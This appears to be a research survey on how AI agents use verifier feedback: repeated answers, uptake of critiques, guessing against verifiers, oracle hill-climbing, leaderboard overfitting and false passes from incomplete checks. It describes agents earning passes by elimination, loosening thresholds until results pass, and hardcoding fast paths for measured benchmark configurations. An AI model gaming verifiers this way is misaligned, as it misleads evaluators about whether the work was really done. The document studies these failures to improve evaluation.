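Qwen's attempts at the bank-account task show that an agent can find a fault and still not fix it. Qwen received the same feedback that Sonnet had used to correct its function's name and pass, but submitted the same code three times. In its fourth attempt, it called the mismatch in names "a copy-paste error in the main problem header" but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to the first.

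Qwen had evidently noticed the problem, and Sonnet's success shows that the feedback message was sufficient. The remaining explanation is that Qwen failed to act on the feedback. However, the prompt itself gave the wrong name, so Qwen may have been following the prompt instead.

Part of the explanation for repeated answers may be that the old answer is still in the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this with six small models that had just watched one of their tool calls fail. Let $C$ be the context before the call, $a$ the failed call and $\pi$ the probability the model gives to writing $a$ next. The change in that probability has two parts:

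$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{\pi(a\mid C)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{receipt})}{\pi(a\mid C)}}_{\text{seeing the old call}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{receipt})}}_{\text{learning that it failed}}$$

All six models became more likely to choose a call after it had failed, the opposite of what error messages are meant to achieve. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it, and seeing the old call accounted for 83% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats more frequent, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

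If this explains Qwen's behavior, the problem lies more in how the harness presents the history than in Qwen's reasoning. But Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the old text's influence weakened as models grew. In Yen and colleagues' test, replacing the earlier attempts with a summary also did little to improve coding success, although they don't report that result for Qwen alone.

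Some models have the opposite problem and abandon correct answers when told they are wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It changed answers without working out what, if anything, was wrong, so a changed answer is weak evidence that an agent found the cause of a failure. Most harnesses in this section would not reveal the loss of correct answers, because they end a run as soon as a submission passes.

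### Early and late gains

Some agents improve mainly on their first retry and others keep improving. Yen and colleagues measure this with an early-gain share and a last-gain share:

$$\text{early}=\frac{\text{Seq@2}-\text{Seq@1}}{\text{Seq@5}-\text{Seq@1}},\qquad \text{last}=\frac{\text{Seq@5}-\text{Seq@4}}{\text{Seq@5}-\text{Seq@1}}.$$

On 30 CLBench tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had an early-gain share of 0.86 and a last-gain share of 0, compared with 0.33 and 0.07 for Opus 4.7. The number of tasks solved after each attempt does not support the conclusion that Gemini responds to feedback much faster, although these shares could suggest it.

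| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

On the first retry, Gemini gained six tasks and Opus gained five. Gemini's early-gain share is much higher than Opus's, mostly because Gemini then almost stopped improving, while Opus solved ten more tasks. Opus's last-gain share of 0.07 represents a single task.

Gemini would rank slightly ahead of Opus if evaluators allowed only two attempts, but Opus would rank far ahead with five. This isn't a fair comparison of the models, because their feedback differed. Opus wrote its own critiques as instructions, while Gemini received questions from GPT-5.2. Qwen3.6 Max's early-gain share was 0.20 in one setup and at least 0.50 in two others, so the timing of gains depends on the feedback and grading as well as on the model.

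### Feedback Friction

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models nearly ideal feedback to test how much of it they could use. Five models from the Llama and Claude 3.7 families worked on nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some problem sets, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if the feedback included it. The model could try up to ten times and saw all its earlier answers with the feedback on each.

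Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback, after allowing for errors in the feedback itself. Models typically improved quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. The best models ended 15 to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the larger gap comes from a handful of them.

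A model then classified the problems that the two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. On each of the four problem sets examined, it attributed 63–100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude didn't use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. Faulty feedback explained up to 31% of the failures, so feedback quality mattered but was seldom the main problem.

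Jiang and colleagues tested four possible causes and found little support for any of them:

- **Overconfidence**: the probability a model gave to its first answer didn't predict whether it would correct it.
- **Familiarity**: models didn't resist feedback more on well-known subjects, as measured by views of their Wikipedia pages.
- **Complexity**: problems with more reasoning steps didn't produce noticeably more resistance.
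- **Particular questions**: different models got stuck on different questions.

Part of the problem was that the model repeated earlier answers. Making its output more random in each round hardly helped. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding those it had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

"Resistance" is used for a model's failure to use feedback, and it doesn't imply that the model could have used it. A comment may correctly identify the faulty step in a solution to a competition problem, yet the model may be unable to do that step properly, which would be a limit in reasoning. Such a limit would also explain why most large models in the test by Lee and colleagues did so well once they knew which checklist items had failed. A checklist item often states what to write, whereas after a comment on a proof the model still has to work out most of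 the correction.

The multiple-choice questions are better evidence of a failure to use feedback. With ten attempts, a model could answer a four-option question by elimination alone, but models often kept resubmitting the same one or two options after the feedback had marked them wrong.

### Do later models still show the effect?

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. A teacher model that had access to the solution or the hidden tests commented on each wrong answer. All four models still failed many problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning after several rounds of feedback. Klissarov and colleagues did not calculate a target accuracy, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the earlier gaps.

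In their main example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a differential equation problem with $-1/(x-t)$. The teacher pointed to the faulty assumption that the solution becomes small. Gemini replied that it saw no error in that assumption and repeated its answer. The teacher then gave a longer hint, and Gemini repeated the answer again without any visible thinking.

The first refusal looks like real resistance. The second is less clear, because following the longer hint would not have led Gemini to the accepted answer. The hint told Gemini to add a small correction to its existing leading term, but the accepted answer, $1+1/\sqrt{x-t}$, has a different leading term.

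Klissarov and colleagues also showed that training can improve how a model uses feedback. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations with a teacher about mathematics problems, rewarding it when it eventually reached the right answer. After this training, its score on linguistics puzzles with a teacher's help rose from 42% to 56%, while ordinary training on single answers left it at 42%. The conversations contained no linguistics, so the model probably improved by using hints better rather than by learning more about the subject. At least some of the original failures were therefore not due to fixed limits in reasoning.

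More recent models still struggle to repair everything after a failure report. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 software projects. The user adds requirements in stages and can report failures, and the agent gets up to two corrective revisions per stage. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct after these revisions. In 20.9% of cases where an agent repaired the reported requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. Of the requirements that had worked at one stage, 11.4% failed a later check.

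This isn't a direct replication of *Feedback Friction*, because the agent gets two revisions rather than ten, a stage passes only if all the software's earlier behavior still works, and the 15.4% covers only stages the agent had already failed once. The 15.4% also isn't a figure for the best model. With failure reports, GPT-6 Astra's project completion rate rose from 68.9% to 72.1%, a difference of two projects, and Grok 4.6's rose from 37.7% to 63.9%. Astra had less left to repair, so its small gain doesn't show that it uses feedback badly.

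### PAIR-Bench: measuring the steps separately

Most of these results are based on whether the whole revised answer passes. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAIR-Bench, which measures several parts of a revision separately. It consists of 440 incorrect programs from the contest site Codeforces, each with more than 100 hidden tests.

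After an unaided first attempt, the harness groups the failed tests by how the program goes wrong and picks the largest group. A second model writes a hint about that group at one of six levels:

1. the symptom, such as an output that is too large
2. the kind of input that causes it
3. the information the program fails to keep track of
4. the part of the code likely to be at fault
5. the missing idea
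6. the direction the repair should take, without code

If the revision fails, the next hint is one level more revealing. If it succeeds, the next group of failures starts with a less revealing hint. The agent gets at most ten revisions in total and three per group.

Let $T$ be all the tests for a program, $G$ the group that the hint concerns, $P$ and $F$ the tests that pass and fail after the revision, and $P'$ and $F'$ those that passed and failed before it. Three of the measures are

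$$\text{targeted repair}=\frac{|G\cap P|}{|G|},\quad \text{broader repair}=\frac{|(F'\setminus G)\cap P|}{|T|},\quad \text{preservation}=1-\frac{|P'\cap F|}{|T|}.$$

The help score gives 6 points for a group repaired after a level 1 hint, falling to 1 point after a level 6 hint, and none if the group stays broken. These are the results for four of the eight models, in percent except for the help score.

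| | Fixed unaided | Targeted repair | Broader repair | Preservation | Help score | Fixed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 98.3 | 4.79 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2 | 59.0 | 11.0 | 93.7 | 3.76 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9 | 55.9 | 8.4 | 95.2 | 3.61 | 90.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 42.6 | 7.8 | 90.2 | 2.76 | 72.0 |

Le and colleagues conclude from the gap between targeted and broader repair that most improvements stay within the group the hint described. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, because targeted repair is a share of the tests in one group and broader repair is a share of all tests. Broader repair is better compared with the share of all tests that each revision newly fixed, which they also report. For DeepSeek this share was 23.9%, so roughly two fifths of the newly fixed tests lay outside the hinted group.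 Across the eight models, that proportion ranges from about 37% to 48%. Repairs therefore generalized a good deal, although fixing a single bug that causes failures in several groups would also count as generalization.

For a similar reason, preservation looks better than it is. Gemma's 90.2% preservation means its average revision broke nearly 10% of all the tests. If only 30% of the tests had been passing before the revision, it would have broken about a third of the program's working behavior. In one run, Gemma made substantial progress and then submitted a program that failed every test.

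The hint levels help show whether an agent has trouble finding the cause of a fault or repairing it. An agent that repairs a program after learning only the symptom has found the cause itself. One that still fails at level 6 probably can't carry out the repair even with directions; an unclear hint is a less likely explanation. But the help score doesn't fully separate these cases, because an agent reaches the more revealing hints only after failed attempts, so a success at level 5 may be partly due to the extra attempts.

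Le and colleagues also ran two models for the same number of turns without hints. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ended at 78.6% and Qwen3 Coder 30B at 57.7%. Retrying accounts for 25 points of Gemini's improvement and hints for 17, while for Qwen, retrying accounts for 22 points and hints for 33. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the hints instead of the usual model, under the same rules about what each hint could reveal, Llama 3.3 70B's final result fell from 85.9% to 75.0%. Some of an agent's apparent weakness in revising therefore comes from the hints it receives.

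### Accurate critiques that go unused

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems in which agents review each other's work, using gpt-oss-120b in every role on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. In the pipeline design, a planner divides up the problem, an executor writes the answer and a reviewer comments on it. In the shared design, three peers discuss a common answer and submit it only when all of them approve.

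| | Pipeline | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the executor usually left the answer unchanged. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the system still submitted the old one. Both designs used the same model, so mathematical ability can't explain the difference in how often critiques changed the answer. The shared design's rules partly explain it, since an answer can't advance while a peer objects. But even in the shared design, far more critiques changed the answer than corrected it, which suggests that reasoning was the main limit once agents acted on a critique.

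Yang and colleagues then required the executor to acknowledge each critique, but the share of useful critiques that changed its answer fell to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could comply by writing an acknowledgment and keeping its answer, much as Qwen described the naming error and kept the wrong name. Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, but only 22.7% of useful critiques changed the answer, still fewer than in the original pipeline. The critique's placement therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't fully explain why so few useful critiques changed the answer. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the executor overlooked the critiques or gave them less weight than its own reasoning.

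The gap in uptake also appeared in a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, where useful critiques changed the answer 9.2% of the time in the pipeline and 74.2% in the shared design. But the designs' overall ranking shifted, so higher uptake doesn't guarantee more solved problems. One reason may be that higher uptake also makes the agent more likely to follow bad advice. When a reviewer in the main experiment objected to a correct answer, the agent kept the answer 92% of the time in the pipeline and 71% in the shared design.

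## Searching for an answer that passes

Some models keep resubmitting multiple-choice options that the feedback has already marked wrong. Others work through the options until one passes. This second behavior is *search against the verifier*, in which the agent uses earlier verdicts to rule out options and choose its next submission, but doesn't correct its analysis.

Suppose an agent has to identify which of four tissues a sample came from. Its analysis points to liver, but the verifier rejects that answer. An agent that searches then submits kidney without opening the data again, and if kidney fails, it submits lung. It will find the right answer by the fourth submission, but its analysis will still point to liver.

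Elimination isn't a problem in itself, because legitimate hypothesis testing also rules things out. An agent that tests hypotheses treats a rejection as evidence about its analysis. It might suspect that it mixed up the sample labels, check them, find the mistake and rerun the analysis, which now points to kidney. The verdict prompted the check, but the agent based its new answer on the data, not on the verdicts as it would in a search. One test of any revision is whether the agent could defend it to someone who had never seen the verdicts.

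Shaked and Nagisetty mention a case that is harder to classify, in which an agent loosens a threshold until a gene list passes. Suppose the agent first keeps genes with a p-value below 0.01, and the list fails. It tries 0.05, which also fails, and then 0.10, which passes. If the task stated a cutoff, the agent is ignoring its instructions. If the task left the cutoff open, the first change is defensible, because 0.05 is a common convention and 0.01 may have been too strict. The only apparent reason for the second change is that the previous list failed. But an agent with a good reason to loosen the cutoff might submit the same three lists, so an evaluator has to look at what the agent did between submissions.

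Changing the length of a list is also likely to help on OmicsBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. When a judging model labeled failed attempts, the most common problem for every agent was submitting far too many or far too few results, which accounted for 25 to 71% of the labels, depending on the agent.

Sometimes a flaw in the task means that an agent can only search for a passing answer. For example, hidden tests may call a function that the task never names, while the verifier reports only a failure.

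### How quickly elimination works

Suppose a form has six fields, each with four options and one criterion. There are $4^6=4{,}096$ ways to fill it in, and the agent has no information about which is right.

With per-criterion verdicts, the agent can start with the first option in every field, then after each submission keep the fields that pass and move the others to their next option. Every field is right by the fourth submission at the latest. With one pass/fail verdict on the whole form, each failure rules out only one of the 4,096 combinations, so the search takes about 2,049 submissions on average and at most 4,096.

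For $m$ fields with $q$ equally likely options each, the chance of success within $K\le q$ submissions is

$$P_{\text{per-criterion}}=\left(\frac{K}{q}\right)^m,\qquad P_{\text{binary}}=\frac{K}{q^m}.$$

| Submissions allowed | Per-criterion verdicts | One binary verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.10% |

With per-criterion verdicts, one extra submission can greatly change the chance of passing by guessing. An agent that only guesses has a $(3/4)^6$, or 17.8%, chance of passing within three submissions, and is certain to pass within four. With a binary verdict, its chance is near zero in both cases.

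A larger answer space makes a passing answer harder to find, as long as the number of allowed submissions doesn't grow with it. With ten options per field and per-criterion verdicts, three submissions succeed 0.07% of the time, about as rarely as with four options and a binary verdict. Ten submissions would make success certain again.

Binary feedback does little to prevent guessing if the answer has only one part. For a single question with four options, "failed" is already a per-criterion verdict, and an agent that guesses three different options will find the answer 75% of the time.

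A numeric score, which tells the agent only how many fields are right, falls between the two kinds of verdict. The agent can change one field at a time and watch the count. If the count rises, the new option is right. If it falls, the old option was right. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and testing one of the two remaining options shows which is right. Completing the whole form this way takes at most 14 submissions.

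A lower pass mark also makes guessing more likely to succeed. If the verifier accepts a form with five of the six fields right, three submissions with per-criterion verdicts succeed 53% of the time instead of 17.8%. With a binary verdict, 19 combinations pass instead of one, so three guesses that differ in every field succeed 1.4% of the time.

Real agents usually know something about the task. An agent that can rule out two options in every field has only 64 combinations left. It needs at most two submissions to pass if it gets per-criterion verdicts, and has a 4.7% chance of passing within three if it gets only a binary verdict. A pass can depend partly on understanding and partly on search, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

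*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measured how more detailed feedback affects a search procedure that does not use a language model. The procedure had to find a hidden program made of seven logic gates, each of which could be AND, OR or XOR, giving 2,187 candidates. One version tried the candidates in a fixed order and received only a pass or fail result for each. It needed 1,094 verifier calls on average. The other version also received, after each failure, one input on which the candidate was wrong and the correct output for that input. It skipped every later candidate that contradicted any of these examples, and it needed 10.42 calls on average and never more than 35.

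Both versions found every target program. Feedback cut the number of calls by a factor of about 100, even though the procedure used it only to rule out candidates. The total work fell by less, because the version with feedback still had to check the skipped candidates against its examples. An agent that sees which tests it failed could in principle rule out candidates the same way, although no one can list all the candidates for an ordinary program.

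Lu's verifier checks every possible input, so any program that passes is correct. The search is a good method for someone who only needs the program, but it becomes misleading when an evaluator takes the pass as evidence that an agent understood the problem.

### Guessing on OmicsBench

OmicsBench makes this kind of search possible because its feedback mode allows up to three attempts at each of the 662 subtasks. Shaked and Nagisetty tested 14 combinations of 12 models and three harnesses, with three runs per task both with and without feedback.

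When an answer scores below the threshold of 0.7, the agent receives the message "Your previous attempt scored below the required threshold," followed by a request to review its approach and write an updated answer. By default, the message doesn't include the score, the threshold, or which part was wrong. If the verifier can't read the answer, the agent learns why.

Shaked and Nagisetty chose a threshold of 0.7 as a compromise. A threshold of 1 would reject a gene list with one extra gene, while a threshold of 0.5 or lower would accept answers that are mostly wrong. They allowed three attempts to limit costs and because a scientist would probably take over after that many revisions.

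For many of the subtasks, the prompt lists the possible answers. In a task on kidney cells, for example, the agent has to select from a list the biological programs that are active in one group of cells. Shaked and Nagisetty regard the agents' guessing on these subtasks as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Their evidence is an informal observation, and they don't report how often the agents guessed.

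The analysis of retries excludes the 177 subtasks with only closed-choice grading, 27% of the total. But the headline mean scores include them, because a task's score is the average over all its subtasks. The gain of 0.09 to 0.13 in the mode with feedback therefore includes any points that agents got by guessing.

Those points could be substantial. If all subtasks had equal weight, an improvement of 0.34 to 0.49 on each closed-choice subtask would account for the entire gain. Random guessing on a question with four options and one right answer improves by 0.50 between the first attempt and the third. But guessing on these subtasks can't explain the whole gain, because scores on the other 485 subtasks also rose with each attempt for every combination.

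Some of the 485 may also be easy to guess. In another subtask on the kidney cells, the agent must say whether each of four genes rises or falls as the cells change into the "VCAM1+" state. The answer is a grouped list of gene names rather than a multiple-choice option, so this subtask presumably stayed in the retry analysis. There are only 16 possible answers, and only eight are plausible because one of the genes is VCAM1, which obviously rises. An agent could guess the right one within three attempts 38% of the time without opening the data.

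Shaked and Nagisetty call the gains an upper bound on how much feedback helps agents recover. They note that any signal of failure lets an agent search for a passing answer, whatever the subtask, and that they haven't measured how much of the gain comes from this. The bound applies only to this feedback message and this budget, since a more informative message might have helped agents correct more of their mistakes. It is also probably loose, because the gain includes any improvement agents would have made by retrying without feedback.

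They propose running that control, checking transcripts for signs of search, and designing feedback that identifies the faulty step without revealing what a passing answer looks like. Checking transcripts would also help with the gene-list case by showing whether the agent had a reason for its new cutoff.

### An oracle that agents could consult

Another study found much less search. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents an *oracle*, a tool that scores the current answer against the reference solution. Agents could call it as many times as they wanted, or not at all. They had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to solve a scientific task, usually by finding and running a specialist model for it.

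The oracle experiment covered 4,800 runs with two models, Qwen-122B and Step-3.7-Flash. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the oracle at least five times and made at least half of the repeated calls after only editing files, without running any code in between. This rule flagged 210 runs, or 4.4%. Agents called the oracle up to 111 times in a single run. The table gives the figures for Qwen-122B first and Step-3.7-Flash second.

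| Task | Items to answer | Runs with five or more calls | Flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the redshift of galaxies | 20 | 21.4%, 19.2% | 9.7%, 14.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on astronomy | 152 | 7.8%, 13.3% | 0.1%, 1.5% |
| Recognizing promoters in DNA | 613 | 21.5%, 19.4% | 2.5%, 1.0% |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 300 | 9.0%, 9.4% | 2.8%, 4.0% |

Search was much harder here than on OmicsBench, so this doesn't contradict the guessing there. An agent that changes one answer at a time might need 306 calls to find the right answers to 152 four-option questions from the total score alone. About two thirds of the flagged runs were on the redshift task, which has the fewest items. Agents were also free to ignore the oracle, and Step-3.7-Flash never called it in 35 to 49% of its runs, depending on the task. OmicsBench, by contrast, returns every failed answer to the agent until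 its attempts run out.

To measure success, Wiedmann and colleagues use a coefficient they call gap closed:

$$G=\frac{S-B}{R-B}.$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ is the score of the language model answering alone, without tools, and $R$ is the score of the specialist model. An agent that does no better than the language model alone gets 0, and one that matches the specialist gets 1. $G$ is calculated only for the three tasks where the specialist is better, which excludes the astronomy questions.

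| | Without oracle | With oracle | With oracle, flagged runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-122B | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.878 |

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that excluding the flagged runs barely changes the results. That is true of the values of $G$ and of Qwen's gain from the oracle, but Step's gain, which was only 0.024, falls by nearly half to 0.013. That drop isn't a clean estimate of what search contributed, because excluding these runs also changes the mix of tasks.

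$G$ is also insensitive on the task where most of the flagged runs occurred. The redshift task uses $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average redshift for every galaxy. The language model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist 0.753. An agent that predicts the average for every galaxy therefore gets

$$G=\frac{0-(-2.701)}{0.753-(-2.701)}=0.78.$$

That useless prediction and the specialist's level are only 0.22 apart, at the top of the scale. Excluding the flagged runs could therefore hardly have lowered the average, even if search had produced every good redshift result among them.

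The flagging rule would also miss several kinds of search. It ignores runs with fewer than five calls, but eliminating wrong answers among four options never takes that many. It also treats running code between calls as a sign of real work. An agent that loosens a threshold, reruns its script and calls the oracle again, ten times in a row, would not be flagged, even though the score may be the only support for its cutoff.

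About 15% of the runs called the oracle five times or more, and the rule flagged fewer than a third of those. The other 500 or so may contain honest corrections, search or both. The rule can also flag harmless behavior, such as repeated attempts to fix a file's format. The 4.4% is therefore the share of runs that showed one recognizable pattern, not an estimate of how often agents search.

### What leaderboard theory adds

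Machine-learning competitions had a version of this problem long before language-model agents existed. Participants submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the subject.

Suppose every label is yes or no. The participant submits many random sets of answers, which score about 50% each, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority vote of the kept sets on each item. Each kept set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the vote's score rises above 50% by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, but its expected score on new items is still 50%.

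Blum and Hardt simulated the leaderboard of Kaggle, a competition platform, using 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack scored well on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too precise to prevent this.

Their remedy is the Ladder, which releases a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A participant therefore can't collect small lucky differences. Because the best score can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, the participant can see only a limited number of different histories. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of

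$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

which grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard because there was little overfitting to correct. Participants could have used the attack, but most were evidently trying to build better models.

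Coarse feedback limits what an agent's search can exploit, and it may do little harm to the agent's results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version of the Ladder on Claude-based agents that trained machine-learning models for eight datasets. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. Agents did at least as well with this one bit as with full scores.

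Coding agents did much better when Yen and colleagues showed them failed tests instead of only a verdict, so this result doesn't hold everywhere. One likely reason is that the machine-learning agents had plenty of training data and could measure most of their progress themselves. A coding agent that has misread a specification may have no way to discover its mistake except through the failed tests.

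Bertran and colleagues also gave agents direct access to the validation data used for feedback and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The experiment changed both the access and the instructions, so it's unclear which mattered more.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that overfitting through repeated queries becomes harder as the number of possible labels grows, which also supports the point about larger answer spaces. The proof assumes that the analyst knows nothing about the labels in advance. In experiments, a good classifier could provide some prior knowledge and narrow the possibilities, much as an agent with partial understanding can rule out some of the options on a form.

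Other parts of the theory fit this case poorly. Blum and Hardt assume that the test items are independent random draws from a larger population, so that a score on the sample estimates performance on the whole. Someone chose each of the five criteria for the shop's report for a reason, and the score isn't meant to estimate an average over a larger set. With so few criteria, the error bound would also be too wide to be useful. Even the redshift task had only 20 galaxies, and some agents called the oracle 111 times.

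When test conditions are few and recognizable, improvements on them may not carry over to other conditions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models speed up GPU programs over repeated rounds, with detailed feedback on a few configurations. Nobody told the models to exploit the benchmark. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 had improvements that did not hold on a held-out one.

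In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 added a special code path for the setting used in every measured configuration. The program became about eight times as fast on the measured configurations but 10% slower than the original on the held-out one. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to this kind of special treatment. Two others were harmless because the held-out configuration had no room for improvement.

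The Ladder also addresses a different failure from the one in the six-field form. It is meant to keep the leaderboard's score close to a submission's true quality. When an agent fills in the form by elimination, the score is accurate because every field is right, and a second check of the same fields would confirm it. But the agent can't fill in the next form any better than before, and to find that out, an evaluator would have to give it a new form without feedback.

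The Ladder would not prevent the elimination either. If it reports every improvement of one field, the agent can change one field at a time, keep each change that improves the score and undo the rest. This takes at most 19 submissions, compared with four when the agent sees the verdict on every field. The Ladder would therefore stop an agent limited to three or five submissions, but not one with McFadyen and colleagues' cap of 999.

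## When passing every criterion is not solving the task

Many verifiers can pass a wrong answer, whereas an agent that fills in a form by elimination ends up with every field right. Suppose the shop's agent has left out 300 dollars of refunds and learns that criterion E failed. It subtracts 300 dollars from the first customer's total instead of working out who received the refunds. The amounts then add up to the takings, so the report passes all five criteria. But the totals are still wrong for the customers who got money back, and the first customer's total is now wrong too.

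What a pass is worth depends on the kind of verifier:

- **Sound**: whatever passes is right. Proof checkers come closest, so *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), on automated theorem proving, can count a theorem as proved once a single attempt passes.
- **Incomplete**: some wrong answers pass because no check covers their mistake. The shop's verifier is incomplete, and so are most test suites. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, already warned that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass faulty programs.
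- **Noisy**: the same answer may pass once and fail the next time, as can happen with a judging model.

A verifier can be both incomplete and noisy. Even a proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant.

### How false passes accumulate

With a sound verifier, another try can only help. With an incomplete or noisy one, it is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Take a task that the agent never gets right, and let each wrong submission pass with probability $f$, independently of the others. If the run stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass within $K$ submissions is

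$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

With $f=5\%$, the chance of at least one false pass is 22.6% within five submissions and 40.1% within ten. Under a cap of 999 submissions, a false pass would be practically certain.

Most agents also submit some right answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a run ends with a right answer when the tries are independent. If a try is right with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $\tau$, then

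$$S_K=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^K\right),\qquad a=\tau p,\quad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

Here $a$ is the chance that a try is right and passes, and $s$ is the chance that it passes, whether right or wrong. As $K$ grows, success approaches $a/s$ and never exceeds it. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 20% of the time can then reach at most 83% success. One that is right 1% of the time can reach at most 17%, because most of its passing answers are wrong.

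The same calculation shows why late passes are less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose the verifier is the same and there are 100 tasks, of which the agent solves 50 half the time and never solves the other 50. The table shows the expected number of passing answers.

| | Passed and right | Passed and wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first submission | 25.0 | 3.8 | 13% |
| At the fifth submission | 1.3 | 2.1 | 62% |
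| Within five submissions | 46.5 | 13.6 | 23% |

By the fifth submission the agent has solved nearly all of the easier tasks, so most of the runs still going are on tasks it can't solve. The recorded score rises by 31 points between the first submission and the fifth, and false passes account for 10 of those points.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the share of false passes, meaning programs that passed their unit tests but had subtle bugs, rose with the number of attempts. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradual for Code Llama. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar rise in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, false passes were more common on problems that had taken five to eight attempts than on those that had taken two. Judging models underestimated the problem, so a second model may not be an adequate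 check on late passes. An evaluator who can inspect only some of the accepted answers should probably start with those that took the most attempts.

### When the tries are not independent

The 22.6% figure is based on each wrong submission having an independent 5% chance of passing. If an agent resubmits the same program to the same tests, it will normally get the same verdict, so resubmitting adds no risk. A noisy judge can give identical submissions different verdicts, so each resubmission is another chance for wrong work to pass.

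The risk may also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose that out of every 20 tasks, the tests for one accept every wrong answer and the tests for the other 19 accept none. The average chance of a false pass is again 5%, but more attempts don't raise it.

Right answers cluster in the same way. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Based on its measured solve rate for each problem, the expected figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

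Adding judges doesn't fully solve this, because judges make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. A majority vote can even make accepted answers less likely to be right. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer 90% of the time, accepts a tenth of the wrong answers 70% of the time each, and always rejects the other wrong answers. If half the answers are right, about 93% of those the judge accepts in a single call are right. Taking the majority of many calls, it accepts all the right answers but also the full tenth of the wrong ones, so only 91% of accepted answers are right. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a loss on MATH-500 but not on the science questions in GPQA.

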